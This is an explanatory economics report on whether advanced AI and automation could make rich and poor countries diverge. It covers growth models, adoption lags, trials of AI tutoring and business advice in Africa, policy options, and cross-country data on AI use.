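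| 1 | 4 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 15 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 per cent | 15 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 17 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.02 per cent | 39 per cent | 0.15 per cent | 21 to 1 |

The poor country loses nothing in the long run here, but it gains almost nothing from a technology that makes the rich country much richer. Inequality also grows more within the rich country. At a σ of 3, wages there eventually rise by about 12 per cent, while labour's share of income falls from 61 to 49 per cent.

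The result depends on how easily robots replace people, and it disappears if σ is 1. (This σ is for robots alone. The elasticity for capital as a whole is probably no greater than one today.) Across 43 countries in 2010, 1 per cent higher wages were associated with about 1.65 per cent more industrial robots per manufacturing worker. Alonso and colleagues take such correlations as a rough sign that σ lies between 1.5 and 3. But high-wage countries also tend to have more engineers and steadier electricity, which could explain part of the pattern. Countries that are not rich can also automate quickly. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 per cent in 2010 to almost 24 per cent in 2016, largely because of China.

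### Why capital might flow to the rich country

Better robots raise the return on investment more in the rich country than in the poor one, because the rich country uses more robots and needs more buildings and equipment to go with them. If money can cross borders, savers in the poor country lend abroad instead of investing at home. In the simulation with a σ of 3, the poor country's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for a long time, and its GDP falls below its starting level before recovering. Wages fall in both countries at first, but they fall further in the poor country and take longer to recover there.

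The outflow also brings in income, because savers earn interest on what they lent. Eventually, people in the poor country consume more than it produces and pay for the difference with income from abroad. Households without savings, however, get the lower wages but none of the interest. A government could prevent the fall in GDP by closing the border to capital, but the country would then lose almost all of its long-run gain in consumption.

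A newer IMF model, which covers Asian economies, has a similar mechanism. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find that well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster right away. Poorer economies adopt it later, and until they do, the rising cost of capital slows their growth. The paper describes the divergence as temporary but potentially long-lasting.

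### How a loss could become permanent

A poor country can also lose through trade if its terms of trade worsen, meaning that the price of its exports falls relative to the price of its imports. If a country sells shirts for $10 each and buys medicine for $10 a box, ten shirts pay for ten boxes. If the price of a shirt falls to $7, ten shirts pay for only seven boxes.

Alonso and colleagues divide workers into skilled and unskilled and let robots replace only the unskilled. They count 30 per cent of workers as skilled in the rich country and 2 per cent in the poor one, based on how many have more than a secondary education. With a single product, dividing workers this way makes the countries diverge less. The rich country gains 23 per cent instead of 39, because robots can take over only part of the work.

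The poor country does worse when the model has two products. It makes only the one that needs more unskilled labour, such as clothing. Cheap robots lower the wages of unskilled workers everywhere, which lowers the price of clothing. The poor country gains little from the robots themselves because it uses so few. If σ is high enough, the fall in its export price outweighs that gain, and its GDP falls permanently in absolute terms, not only relative to the rich country's.

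The direction of this effect depends on which workers robots replace. Alonso and colleagues note that if robots replaced skilled rather than unskilled workers, the price of the poor country's product would rise. Today's AI is much better at office work than at sewing, so for some years it could improve a clothing exporter's terms of trade while harming countries that export call-centre or back-office services. The permanent loss is mainly a risk for later, when robots become good at manual work.

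### The loss of low-wage manufacturing

In Alonso and colleagues' model, no product is better for growth than any other. If robots bring clothing production back to the rich country, the poor country loses income but not a chance to learn. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, think the poor country would lose that chance too. They regard export manufacturing as the one strategy that has been enormously successful for developing countries over the past fifty years. South Korea chose industry even though advisers told it that its comparative advantage was in growing rice. Like other East Asian countries, it started with goods that needed cheap labour and moved on to more complex ones as its firms learned. The factories also provided jobs, tax revenue and the foreign currency to pay for imports.

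Korinek and Stiglitz expect automation to close this route, at least as a stand-alone strategy. The jobs that companies moved abroad to save on wages are often the easiest to automate, and highly automated factories can operate close to their customers. Manufacturing's share of employment was already falling worldwide. The timing is especially bad for Africa, which will supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force up to 2030, according to Alonso and colleagues.

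In a simple model, such a country can lose while the world gains. Suppose world output is K^α L^(1−α) and the poor country supplies only labour. Firms can adopt a technology that raises α, capital's share of income, from one-third to 0.4. Capital is measured in units such that the technology leaves output unchanged when there is one unit per worker. If there are two units per worker, adopting it raises world output by 5 per cent but lowers wages by 6 per cent, and the poor country's income falls by the same proportion. When α is one-third, a small increase in α raises wages only if there are more than about 4.5 units of capital per worker.

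If capital and labour were the only inputs to production, and investors kept demanding the same return, they would eventually accumulate enough capital to push wages back up. But if land or minerals are scarce, their owners may capture the gains instead. A government could tax the winners within its own country to compensate the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that nobody has the power to do so between countries. A densely populated country that pays for its food by exporting simple manufactured goods could be in serious trouble if the price of those goods collapsed.

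AI could also reduce demand for some natural resources, which would hurt oil exporters, though exporters of rare earth metals might do well. Poor countries could find it harder to catch up in knowledge, because private companies own much of the expertise and data behind AI, whereas many earlier technologies came from publicly funded research.

These arguments give little indication of when the gap might widen. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that the effects of AI are uncertain, but think even a 10 per cent chance of large-scale labour-saving innovation would justify preparing for it. The risk is greatest for countries that have not yet industrialised. Korinek and Stiglitz count those that already have, such as China, among the possible winners.

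### How a fixed lag becomes a larger gap

So far, both countries have had access to the same technology at the same time. An adoption lag would add to the gap between them, and would add more the faster the leader grew. If a follower is D years behind on the same path and growth is steady at a rate g, the leader's income is

e^(g × D)

times the follower's. The table gives this ratio.

| Growth per year | 5 years behind | 10 years behind | 20 years behind |
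|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 per cent | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 per cent | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 18 per cent | 2.5 | 6.0 | 37 |

The leader is therefore about 1.2 times as rich as a country ten years behind if both grow at 2 per cent a year, and 6 times as rich if both grow at 18 per cent. (The formula compounds growth continuously. With yearly compounding, the second figure is 5.2.) This simplified illustration assumes that the two countries differ only in timing. At 3.5 per cent, the growth rate that economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected in the late 2040s if AI progressed rapidly, a ten-year lag produces only a slightly larger gap than it does now.

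The August 2026 post from Coefficient Giving builds a fuller model on the same idea. Output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1−f)

where f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f rises, more of production relies on capital, which people can accumulate, and growth speeds up. In the leading economies, f follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. The poor countries follow the same curve ten years later.

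The central scenario assumes that full automation takes 15 years once it starts. This is a compromise between about 5 years, if the whole economy changed as fast as software, and about 30, if AI spread more like electric motors. Growth then reaches 18 per cent a year, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation. The model covers 25 years and the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is now $4,200.

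At the end of that period, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. If 2 of the 18 percentage points of growth would have happened anyway, only the other 16 are delayed by ten years, and e^1.6 is about 5. For a country like Mali, whose income is already one twenty-fifth of Britain's, another factor of 5 would make the ratio about 125 to 1.

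The shortfall is measured against a world in which poor countries adopt AI immediately. In the model, they still end up far richer than they are today. Over the 25 years, the shortfall totals $1.2 quadrillion in today's money, about eleven times the world's annual output.

This sum depends on robots being able to do most physical work, from cooking to construction. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point matters much less if AI automates only cognitive tasks. Poor countries could then specialise in physical work that the rest of the world still needed. The production function also has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so jobs that resist automation hold growth back less than they would at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. The model is best read as an estimate of what a lag would cost if the most optimistic forecasts for the frontier were right.

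### Why poor countries might lag by ten years

Coefficient Giving gives four reasons to expect a lag:

- Rich economies rely more on cognitive work such as law and banking, which AI is likely to automate first. Farming and mining are much more important in Mali.
- Robots and self-driving vehicles are expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest rates to finance them.
- Low wages make automation less worthwhile.
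- Machines need reliable electricity, internet connections and capable managers. An AI-powered robot can join a Chinese car plant straight away, but Zambia has no car plants for it to join.

Automation becomes worthwhile later in countries with lower wages, and the lag can be estimated in years. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. The technical note to the model in *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) calculates the lag by multiplying the time the cost of automation takes to halve by the number of halvings needed to cover the wage gap. If the cost halves every three years, a tenfold gap produces a lag of ten years. The gap between Seattle and Lilongwe is more than thirtyfold, which produces a lag of about 15 years.

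Alonso and colleagues' equations imply a similar lag if robots keep improving after their productivity doubles and no capital moves between the countries. At a σ of 3, robots in the rich country can sustain growth without more workers once they are about 4 times as productive as at the start. In the poor country, they have to be about 55 times as productive, because lower TFP makes every machine less useful. If robots became twice as productive every three years, the poor country would reach its threshold about 11 years after the rich one.

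Coefficient Giving cites the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who measured how long 25 technologies took to reach 139 countries over about two centuries. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to. The internet arrived about 6 years after it reached rich countries, and personal computers and mobile phones arrived 6 to 8 years after. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology once it arrives has widened. Smartphones, which are far cheaper than an automated factory, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

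The ten-year lag is therefore a judgement rather than an estimate. Arrival dates suggest a shorter lag, but having a chatbot on a phone is very different from automating half of a country's work. The widening gap in intensity of use is a larger problem for the model, because it suggests that some countries may never use a technology as fully as the leaders do.

### Followers that never finish

Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected to a draft of the post because the model assumes that every country eventually completes the same transition. Historically, Andersen argued, many followers didn't. Much of the world still hasn't fully adopted electricity or the effective use of computers, generations after they arrived elsewhere. The few countries that reached the frontier used low wages to enter export markets and reinvested what they earned. If AI automates low-wage work,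 poor countries could lose this way into export markets, as Korinek and Stiglitz also fear.

Coefficient Giving accepts that a fixed ten-year lag is probably too optimistic, and says it made this assumption to keep the model simple. Poor infrastructure, conflict or weak institutions could leave a country with permanently less automation or with slower growth. If its growth stayed slower, the income ratio would rise without limit, whereas with a fixed lag the gap stops widening once both countries have finished automating.

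Countries that fell behind could catch up quickly if growth by then came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free, but it would be much harder if growth came mainly from expensive machines that have owners and must be shipped. Even if the gap eventually closed, billions of people would have much lower incomes for many years.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson, who also worked on the thresholds for explosive growth, goes further in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asks whether the leading country could come to produce almost all of the world's output without fighting anyone, and calls the conclusions tentative.

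The argument begins with explosive growth in countries that neither trade nor learn from each other. Each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output, because a larger economy can invest more in machines and research. In symbols,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. Suppose one country is twice as large as another, so it initially grows by 4 per cent a year while the other grows by 2. After 20 years it is 6 times as large, and after 24 years it is 26 times as large. Neither has better technology for any given level of output. The gap grows because the larger country is further along a path that keeps getting steeper.

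Trade weakens this argument. If countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, and the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. The countries producing the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. But Britain started from a very small share, which is much easier to multiply. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so it is more plausible that a bloc would outgrow the rest than that a single country would.

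No country makes everything it needs, and rebuilding the supply chain for advanced chips alone would be very costly. Davidson replies that an economy that doubled every year could recover in under two years even if its output fell by two-thirds. A leading country might accept that loss, or threaten to cut off trade to negotiate better terms.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Copying an invention is usually easier than making it, and most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn a great deal by showing German firms how to build robots in German factories. If those companies competed hard enough, the German firms might keep most of the profit. To outgrow the rest of the world, the United States would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take an unusually well-coordinated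 government, and that the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's restrictions on chip exports to keep authoritarian rivals behind.

A lead gained in this way might be temporary, since followers could catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This suggestion is much more speculative than the argument about growth.

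LessWrong readers debated how quickly rivals could copy the leader's technology in their comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. One commenter, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, argued that people take apart and copy products at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and anything a rival copied would already be obsolete. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, perhaps bought from the leader's own companies, and that it would speed up copying as well as invention. The commenter doubted that the leader would sell its best systems. Davidson conceded that copying could be too slow if rivals were six months behind during a very rapid acceleration.

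Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, questioned whether economic dominance would bring control over other countries. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but their nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to either. Davidson agreed that the essay had overlooked this, but replied that a large enough technological lead might eventually defeat a nuclear deterrent. Nuclear deterrence is a good reason to doubt that a rich country could rule the others, but it doesn't stop the income gap from widening.

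Much of the dispute about a short lead depends on how fast machines can multiply. Suppose the leader owns a quarter of the world's productive capital and everyone else's stays constant. To own half within six months, it would have to triple its capital, which means doubling it about every four months. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all human work, and most of Binder's estimates for today's production methods are between one and three years. At one doubling a year, a six-month lead would raise the leader's share from 25 to only 32 per cent, and reaching half would take a lead of about 19 months.

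## What could let poorer countries catch up?

The delay before poorer countries adopt a new technology has been getting shorter. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, they widely adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich countries did, electricity about 40 years after, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. Coefficient Giving assumes a lag of ten years for AI, which would halve the delay again. People who expect convergence think AI could spread even faster.

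### The case for convergence

Companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral publish the internal settings of their open-weight language models, so anyone can download, run and adapt the models. Electricity, by contrast, needed power stations and cables in every country that wanted it. The largest American cloud companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's GDP, but a developer in Buenos Aires can build on free models without paying for any of that infrastructure.

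Running a model for millions of people still takes chips and electricity, and the United States and China control much of the supply of advanced chips and cloud computing. The share of notable new models that are open has also fallen steadily since 2020. A deeper problem is that copying software doesn't automate a factory. In a study for the OECD, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) point out that poor countries leapt ahead with mobile phones but not with advanced automation of production.

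AI could also supply expertise that takes generations to train. A nurse with the right software can screen medical images that would otherwise wait for a specialist. Coefficient Giving's example is a Nigerian firm that struggles to run a chemical plant because it cannot find chemical engineers. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and make people more productive in another 16.2 per cent. The figures for high-income countries are 14.2 and 18.7 per cent, so poorer countries could get almost as much help from AI with about a third of the disruption.

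However, AI expertise doesn't always transfer well to poorer countries. One medical tool recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it reflected how doctors practise in high-income countries. Another, which checks for diabetic eye disease, rejected more than 20 per cent of the photographs nurses took because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training data. Local data can fix such faults, but even with perfect advice, businesses such as chemical plants still need electricity and loans.

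Poor countries might gain even more if AI automates cognitive work long before physical work. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, output rises by 19 per cent if cognitive work, which earns a third of income, becomes almost free. If the same held for the whole world, manual work, machines and land would earn all of this larger income instead of two-thirds of the original, so their combined earnings would rise by 78 per cent. A country that supplied only these inputs at world prices could therefore gain 78 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the world as a whole.

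That is an upper limit. The owners of machines and land might take most of the gain, and office workers who lost their jobs would compete for manual ones. Much physical work, such as cleaning and building, is also hard to export. Countries that sell office services could end up worse off. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, though other studies find no effect or even an increase. The whole advantage would disappear once robots became good at manual work.

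Trade could also spread the benefits. Poor countries could import cheaper goods and sell more minerals, energy and tourism to richer customers. Chips, electronics and other goods used to build AI rose from about 13 per cent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 per cent at the end of 2025, and low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports. But the biggest exporters in this group were China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, which already had factories. Coefficient Giving sees no reason why automation abroad would make Ethiopia's garment industry more competitive, and expects the gains from minerals and tourism to be narrow. Cheaper imports also help people less when they have little income to spend.

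Finally, rich countries might slow their own automation. Strong unions, professional bodies and regulators could keep human doctors and drivers at work in Paris while Nairobi automated freely. Coefficient Giving doubts this would be enough, because competition between the United States, China and Europe discourages strict rules. Even if the rich democracies did regulate heavily, the Gulf states and richer middle-income countries would be better placed than Mali to benefit.

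### What happened when people tried it

The most informative business trial tested AI as an adviser. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyans who ran small businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food outlets. They gave a randomly chosen group free use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and gave the rest a business guide, which hardly anyone used. Over the next two months, they surveyed both groups about revenue and profits.

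On average, the AI assistant made no detectable difference. Businesses that had performed above the median beforehand improved by about 15 per cent, while the weaker half did about 8 per cent worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 per cent and describes the gain only as possible.

Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, nearly two dozen suggestions each on average, but they chose different suggestions to follow. Weaker owners tended to cut prices and buy advertising, which can easily lose money. Stronger owners found specific improvements, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. A better model might not solve this problem unless it knew the business well enough to help the owner choose. The trial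 was short and its typical participant was a 26-year-old with a college degree, so the results may not apply to older or less educated traders.

Schools have produced more encouraging results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested after-school English tutoring in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. A lottery among interested pupils decided who could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in 2024. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then used GPT-4, while teachers set the opening prompts and kept the pupils on task. Despite power cuts and internet failures, pupils who won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, and 0.21 higher in the ordinary end-of-year exam. A gain of 0.23 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

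The sessions came on top of normal lessons, so part of the gain may reflect extra hours of supervised English. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) avoids this problem. Its trial in late 2025 included 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons, and the others continued as usual. Teachers in both groups had the same training. Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

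Stronger pupils gained more in both countries. The estimates from Sierra Leone imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average, but only 0.06 for one who started equally far below. Together with the Kenyan results, this suggests that AI helps most where people can already judge and use its output. If the same were true of countries, AI would help the best-run poor countries catch up and do much less for the rest.

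The claimed gains of one to two extra years of schooling are large partly because ordinary schools in poorer countries teach so little. *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the conversion to an estimate that a school year there raises test scores by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. The Nigerian figure of 1.5 to 2 years also matches the gain of 0.31 standard deviations on the whole test, which included questions about computers and AI. The gain in English alone would give 1.1 to 1.5 years.

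An earlier trial in Ghana had similar results. Pupils used Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message, for an hour a week over eight months, at a cost of about $5 each. They gained 5.1 points on a 35-question test, against 2.1 points for the control group. A quarter of the pupils dropped out, which makes the comparison less reliable. AI can also harm learning, as in a trial in Türkiye where pupils who used it to get answers instead of explanations did worse later.

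Good evidence on health is much scarcer. The World Bank reports that, in a review of 9,762 studies of AI in health care, only 57 tested a tool for front-line staff with real patients in places with few resources, and just 17 measured its causal effect on health, quality of care or efficiency. In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often. In Bangladesh, AI-assisted imaging let clinics screen nearly 40 per cent more people a day for diabetic eye disease, but neither result shows how many people became healthier.

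Farmers can benefit from AI without using a chatbot. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI system gave farmers better weather forecasts before they planted. A farmer who expects a poor season can avoid wasting money on seed and fertiliser. Some smallholders spent up to a third more on their farms, while others cut back and saved as much as $560 each, though these are the largest effects, not the averages.

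These gains are worthwhile but small compared with the fivefold income shortfall in Coefficient Giving's scenario. If AI tutoring gave every child the equivalent of 1.5 extra years of school, their later earnings would rise by about 15 per cent, based on the common estimate of 10 per cent per year of school. It would take roughly forty years for the whole workforce to benefit. The trials also tested AI as a tool for people, so they provide little evidence about what happens when it replaces them.

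### What the World Bank and the OECD conclude

A World Bank report advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages and conditions, and to leave building frontier models for later, if at all. In announcing the report, the Bank suggested that AI could let these countries "do in a decade what might otherwise take a century". The report's projections are more modest. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones.

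Developing economies would still grow faster, but by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9. Over ten years, the ratio between the two groups' total output would shrink by about 12 per cent instead of 25. AI would make poorer countries richer while roughly halving the speed at which they catch up. Their populations are also growing faster, so incomes per person would converge even more slowly.

The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains from AI between rich and developing countries to lower use of AI in developing countries, and the rest to their having fewer jobs that suit it. Governments can do more to increase the use of AI than to change the mix of jobs. But the Bank thinks use is unlikely to grow fast enough to close the gap soon, and sees a high probability that AI will increase inequality between countries. It chose not to predict whether AI will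 match human thinking in almost every task, so its projections cannot be used to judge the most dramatic scenarios.

Chaar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about low- and lower-middle-income countries, which have 45 per cent of the world's people. They consider the factors in Acemoglu's formula and find no clear evidence that the saving per task is smaller in poor countries. But AI can do fewer of the tasks there, and firms use it less widely, because farming and basic services dominate these economies and many people lack electricity, schooling or money for AI tools. A young workforce and knowledge from abroad should help, but probably not enough to offset these weaknesses. Their review is mostly qualitative, so it identifies obstacles better than it predicts growth rates. In related work, the OECD projects that AI will add only 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over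 the next decade in countries that lack complementary skills and infrastructure.

### Would a gap close later?

If a gap opens, how it changes depends on how fast the leading countries and those behind them grow. Coefficient Giving describes four possible paths.

| Path | Growth at the frontier | Growth in poorer countries | Ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap stays | Remains high | Reaches the same rate, but later | Stops widening and never closes |
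| It fades | Falls back after a boom | Has the same boom later | Returns to its old level |
| It explodes | Keeps rising | Keeps rising, but later | Widens without limit |
| It reverses | Remains high | Overtakes the frontier's rate | Narrows |

The first two paths both require poorer countries to complete the same transition as the leaders, which many never did with electricity. The third, in which the gap fades, also requires the boom at the frontier to end. It has the best historical support because the booms from electricity and computers both ended, but it would be less likely if machines could keep producing more machines.

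An explosion requires growth to keep accelerating, and shortages of land and energy would eventually stop that. The gap would then follow one of the other paths, unless the leaders had used their advantage to make the gap permanent. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of what is now Coefficient Giving, warned in 2021 that whoever holds power when such technology arrives might lock in that position indefinitely. Coefficient Giving considers this path too hard to predict, because extreme abundance might also make differences in income unimportant.

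Standard growth theory offers some hope that poorer countries could catch up, because an extra machine should be most valuable where machines are scarce. Robots may not fit that pattern at first. Working day and night, Binder's $30,000 humanoid robot would pay for itself in about six weeks at American wages. In Lilongwe, Malawi, where labour costs about $1 an hour, it would take nearly three and a half years, excluding electricity and repairs. That could still be a good investment, but investors would send robots to America first, and to Malawi only once returns in America had fallen a long way.

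Even if the divergence reversed, catching up would be slow. If incomes in poorer countries gained on the frontier by 5 per cent a year, closing a fivefold gap would take 33 years. At 10 per cent, it would take 17. This is why Coefficient Giving cares about the delay even if the gap eventually closes. In its central scenario, each year sooner that poorer countries adopt AI is worth $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's annual output.

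### Policies that could change the outcome

That figure gives the value of a shorter delay, but nobody has shown how much any policy would shorten it. Electricity and internet access are the most obvious places to start. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity, and about two-thirds lack a consistent internet connection. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring power to 300 million people in the region by 2030 through a programme called Mission 300. Some evidence suggests that reliability matters as much as access. In Mali, when a mobile app for community health workers became more reliable, workers were more than twice as likely to complete their expected number of home visits.

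Access to computing matters more for firms that build AI tools than for those that use them. India offers subsidised computing to start-ups and researchers, and the African Union has jointly financed regional data centres. A small country could spend heavily on its own data centre and still depend on foreign chips, so the World Bank favours shared centres that run open models. For most firms, providing information may be a cheaper way to help. Companies in six developing countries gave lack of knowledge and high cost as their main reasons for not using AI. In an international trial, start-ups that learned how other firms used AI adopted 44 per cent more of it and almost doubled their revenue. Those start-ups had already joined a programme for ambitious firms, so a village shop would probably gain less.

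Finance becomes more important as automation moves from software to machines. The robot in Lilongwe saves about $8,800 a year. Interest on a $30,000 loan would use up $2,400 of that saving at 8 per cent, but $7,500 at 25 per cent. Partial credit guarantees, in which a public lender covers some of the losses if a borrower defaults, could lower rates. AI may also help banks to judge borrowers who have no credit history. An AI model at the Brazilian bank Nubank cut lending risk by an estimated 70 per cent for the same groups of borrowers. But better credit scores would not remove the extra interest that investors charge when they consider a whole country risky.

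Migration lets people use a rich country's machines and institutions without waiting for their own country to acquire them. The evidence that it raises incomes is unusually strong because New Zealand allocates some visas to Tongans by lottery. David McKenzie, John Gibson and Steven Stillman found that moving more than tripled the winners' incomes within a year. If AI made office work cheap but left care and construction to people, migration would also let poor countries supply labour that must be provided in person. But if robots could do those jobs too, rich countries would have less reason to admit workers, so migration is most promising before full automation.

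Poor countries could also own part of the automated economy abroad. Norway already invests its oil revenue in companies around the world on behalf of its citizens. An investment of $1,000 that grew by 18 per cent a year, the growth rate in Korinek and Suh's automated economy, would be worth about $12,000 after 15 years. Actual returns could be much lower, because share prices may already reflect high hopes for AI. Few poor governments have money to spare for foreign shares, and the countries where the companies operate could tax away the profits.

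With direct transfers, poorer countries would not need to save first. The 5.4 billion people in Coefficient Giving's model have a combined income of about $23 trillion. Doubling it would take about a quarter of everyone else's income today, but only 2.6 per cent if everyone else became ten times as rich. Cash transfers work well. A large randomised study in rural Kenya, where a charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households, found that nearby families who received nothing also became better off, and that prices hardly rose. Persuading rich countries to pay would be harder, since they now give less than 0.5 per cent of their national income in aid.

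## How unequal are AI use and its estimated gains across countries today?

The United States hosts most of the world's known AI computing power but ranks only 21st in the share of people who use AI. A country's position therefore depends on whether we measure who has the chips and the best models, who uses AI, or which businesses pay to use it in production. Paid use in production matters most for income gaps but is the hardest to compare across countries.

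### The Council of Economic Advisers' argument

The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether the world should expect a second Great Divergence if AI proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. It compares countries on investment, performance and adoption rather than using a model, and finds that the United States is first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. The implied argument is that today's leaders in AI will widen their lead.

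The Council offers little evidence for that last step. It sets aside AI that could do every human task, although such AI is the most likely cause of a divergence on the scale of the nineteenth century. The highest estimate it collects for narrower AI is a 45 per cent rise in American GDP over ten years. If other countries gained nothing, the ratio of American incomes to theirs would rise by 45 per cent, whereas the ratio of incomes in the Western Offshoots to those in Sub-Saharan Africa more than tripled between 1820 and 1950.

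The Council also works for the president, and its report ends with policies that the Trump administration hopes will secure American dominance in AI. Most of the report's statistics come from outside researchers and are useful, but some of its comparisons are closer to advocacy. For example, the Council compares growth of 2.5 per cent a year since late 2022 among members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, with 1.1 per cent for the G7 countries. The partnership began only in 2025, so it cannot explain most of that difference.

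### Computing power and leading models

Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, a ratio of 12 to 1. China's public sector also spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025. Adding this to China's private investment would cut the ratio to less than 2 to 1, although the figures are for different years and the US total excludes public spending.

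In Epoch AI's data, which the Council uses, the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, but the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity. If they cover 15 per cent and the United States has half of the rest, its share of the total is about 54 per cent. The data record where chips are, not who controls them, so a data centre that OpenAI and Nvidia help to build in the United Arab Emirates counts as Emirati. Chinese developers have trained almost all their models on American hardware, so China's position depends partly on American export controls.

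The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in computing. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* of November 2025, which the Council quotes, only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel. Israel was last of the seven, and its best model was only 11 months behind the American frontier. The Council also counts 331 large AI systems in 2024, of which 154 were American. But its threshold for "large" is roughly the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model, so this count is a poor guide to who leads today.

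### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the most regular figures on AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period, and compares the "Global North" with the "Global South" (roughly, richer and poorer countries). The 2025 figures below come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), those for early 2026 from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

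| Period | Global North (per cent) | Global South (per cent) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, as news reports said, but the ratio has hardly changed because use has grown by about a quarter in both. If use in the South kept growing at its recent pace of just under 3 percentage points a year, it would reach the North's present level in four to five years. This estimate is rough because the early figures cover half-years and the later ones quarters, but it is well below the ten-year lag that Coefficient Giving assumes for automation.

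Differences between individual countries are much larger. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3 per cent of working-age people in the UAE used generative AI, compared with 64.3 per cent in Singapore and 13.4 per cent in Thailand, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. The share was close to 50 per cent in Ireland, France and Norway, and it was 33 per cent in the United States. In South Korea, it rose from 37.1 to 40.6 per cent in one quarter.

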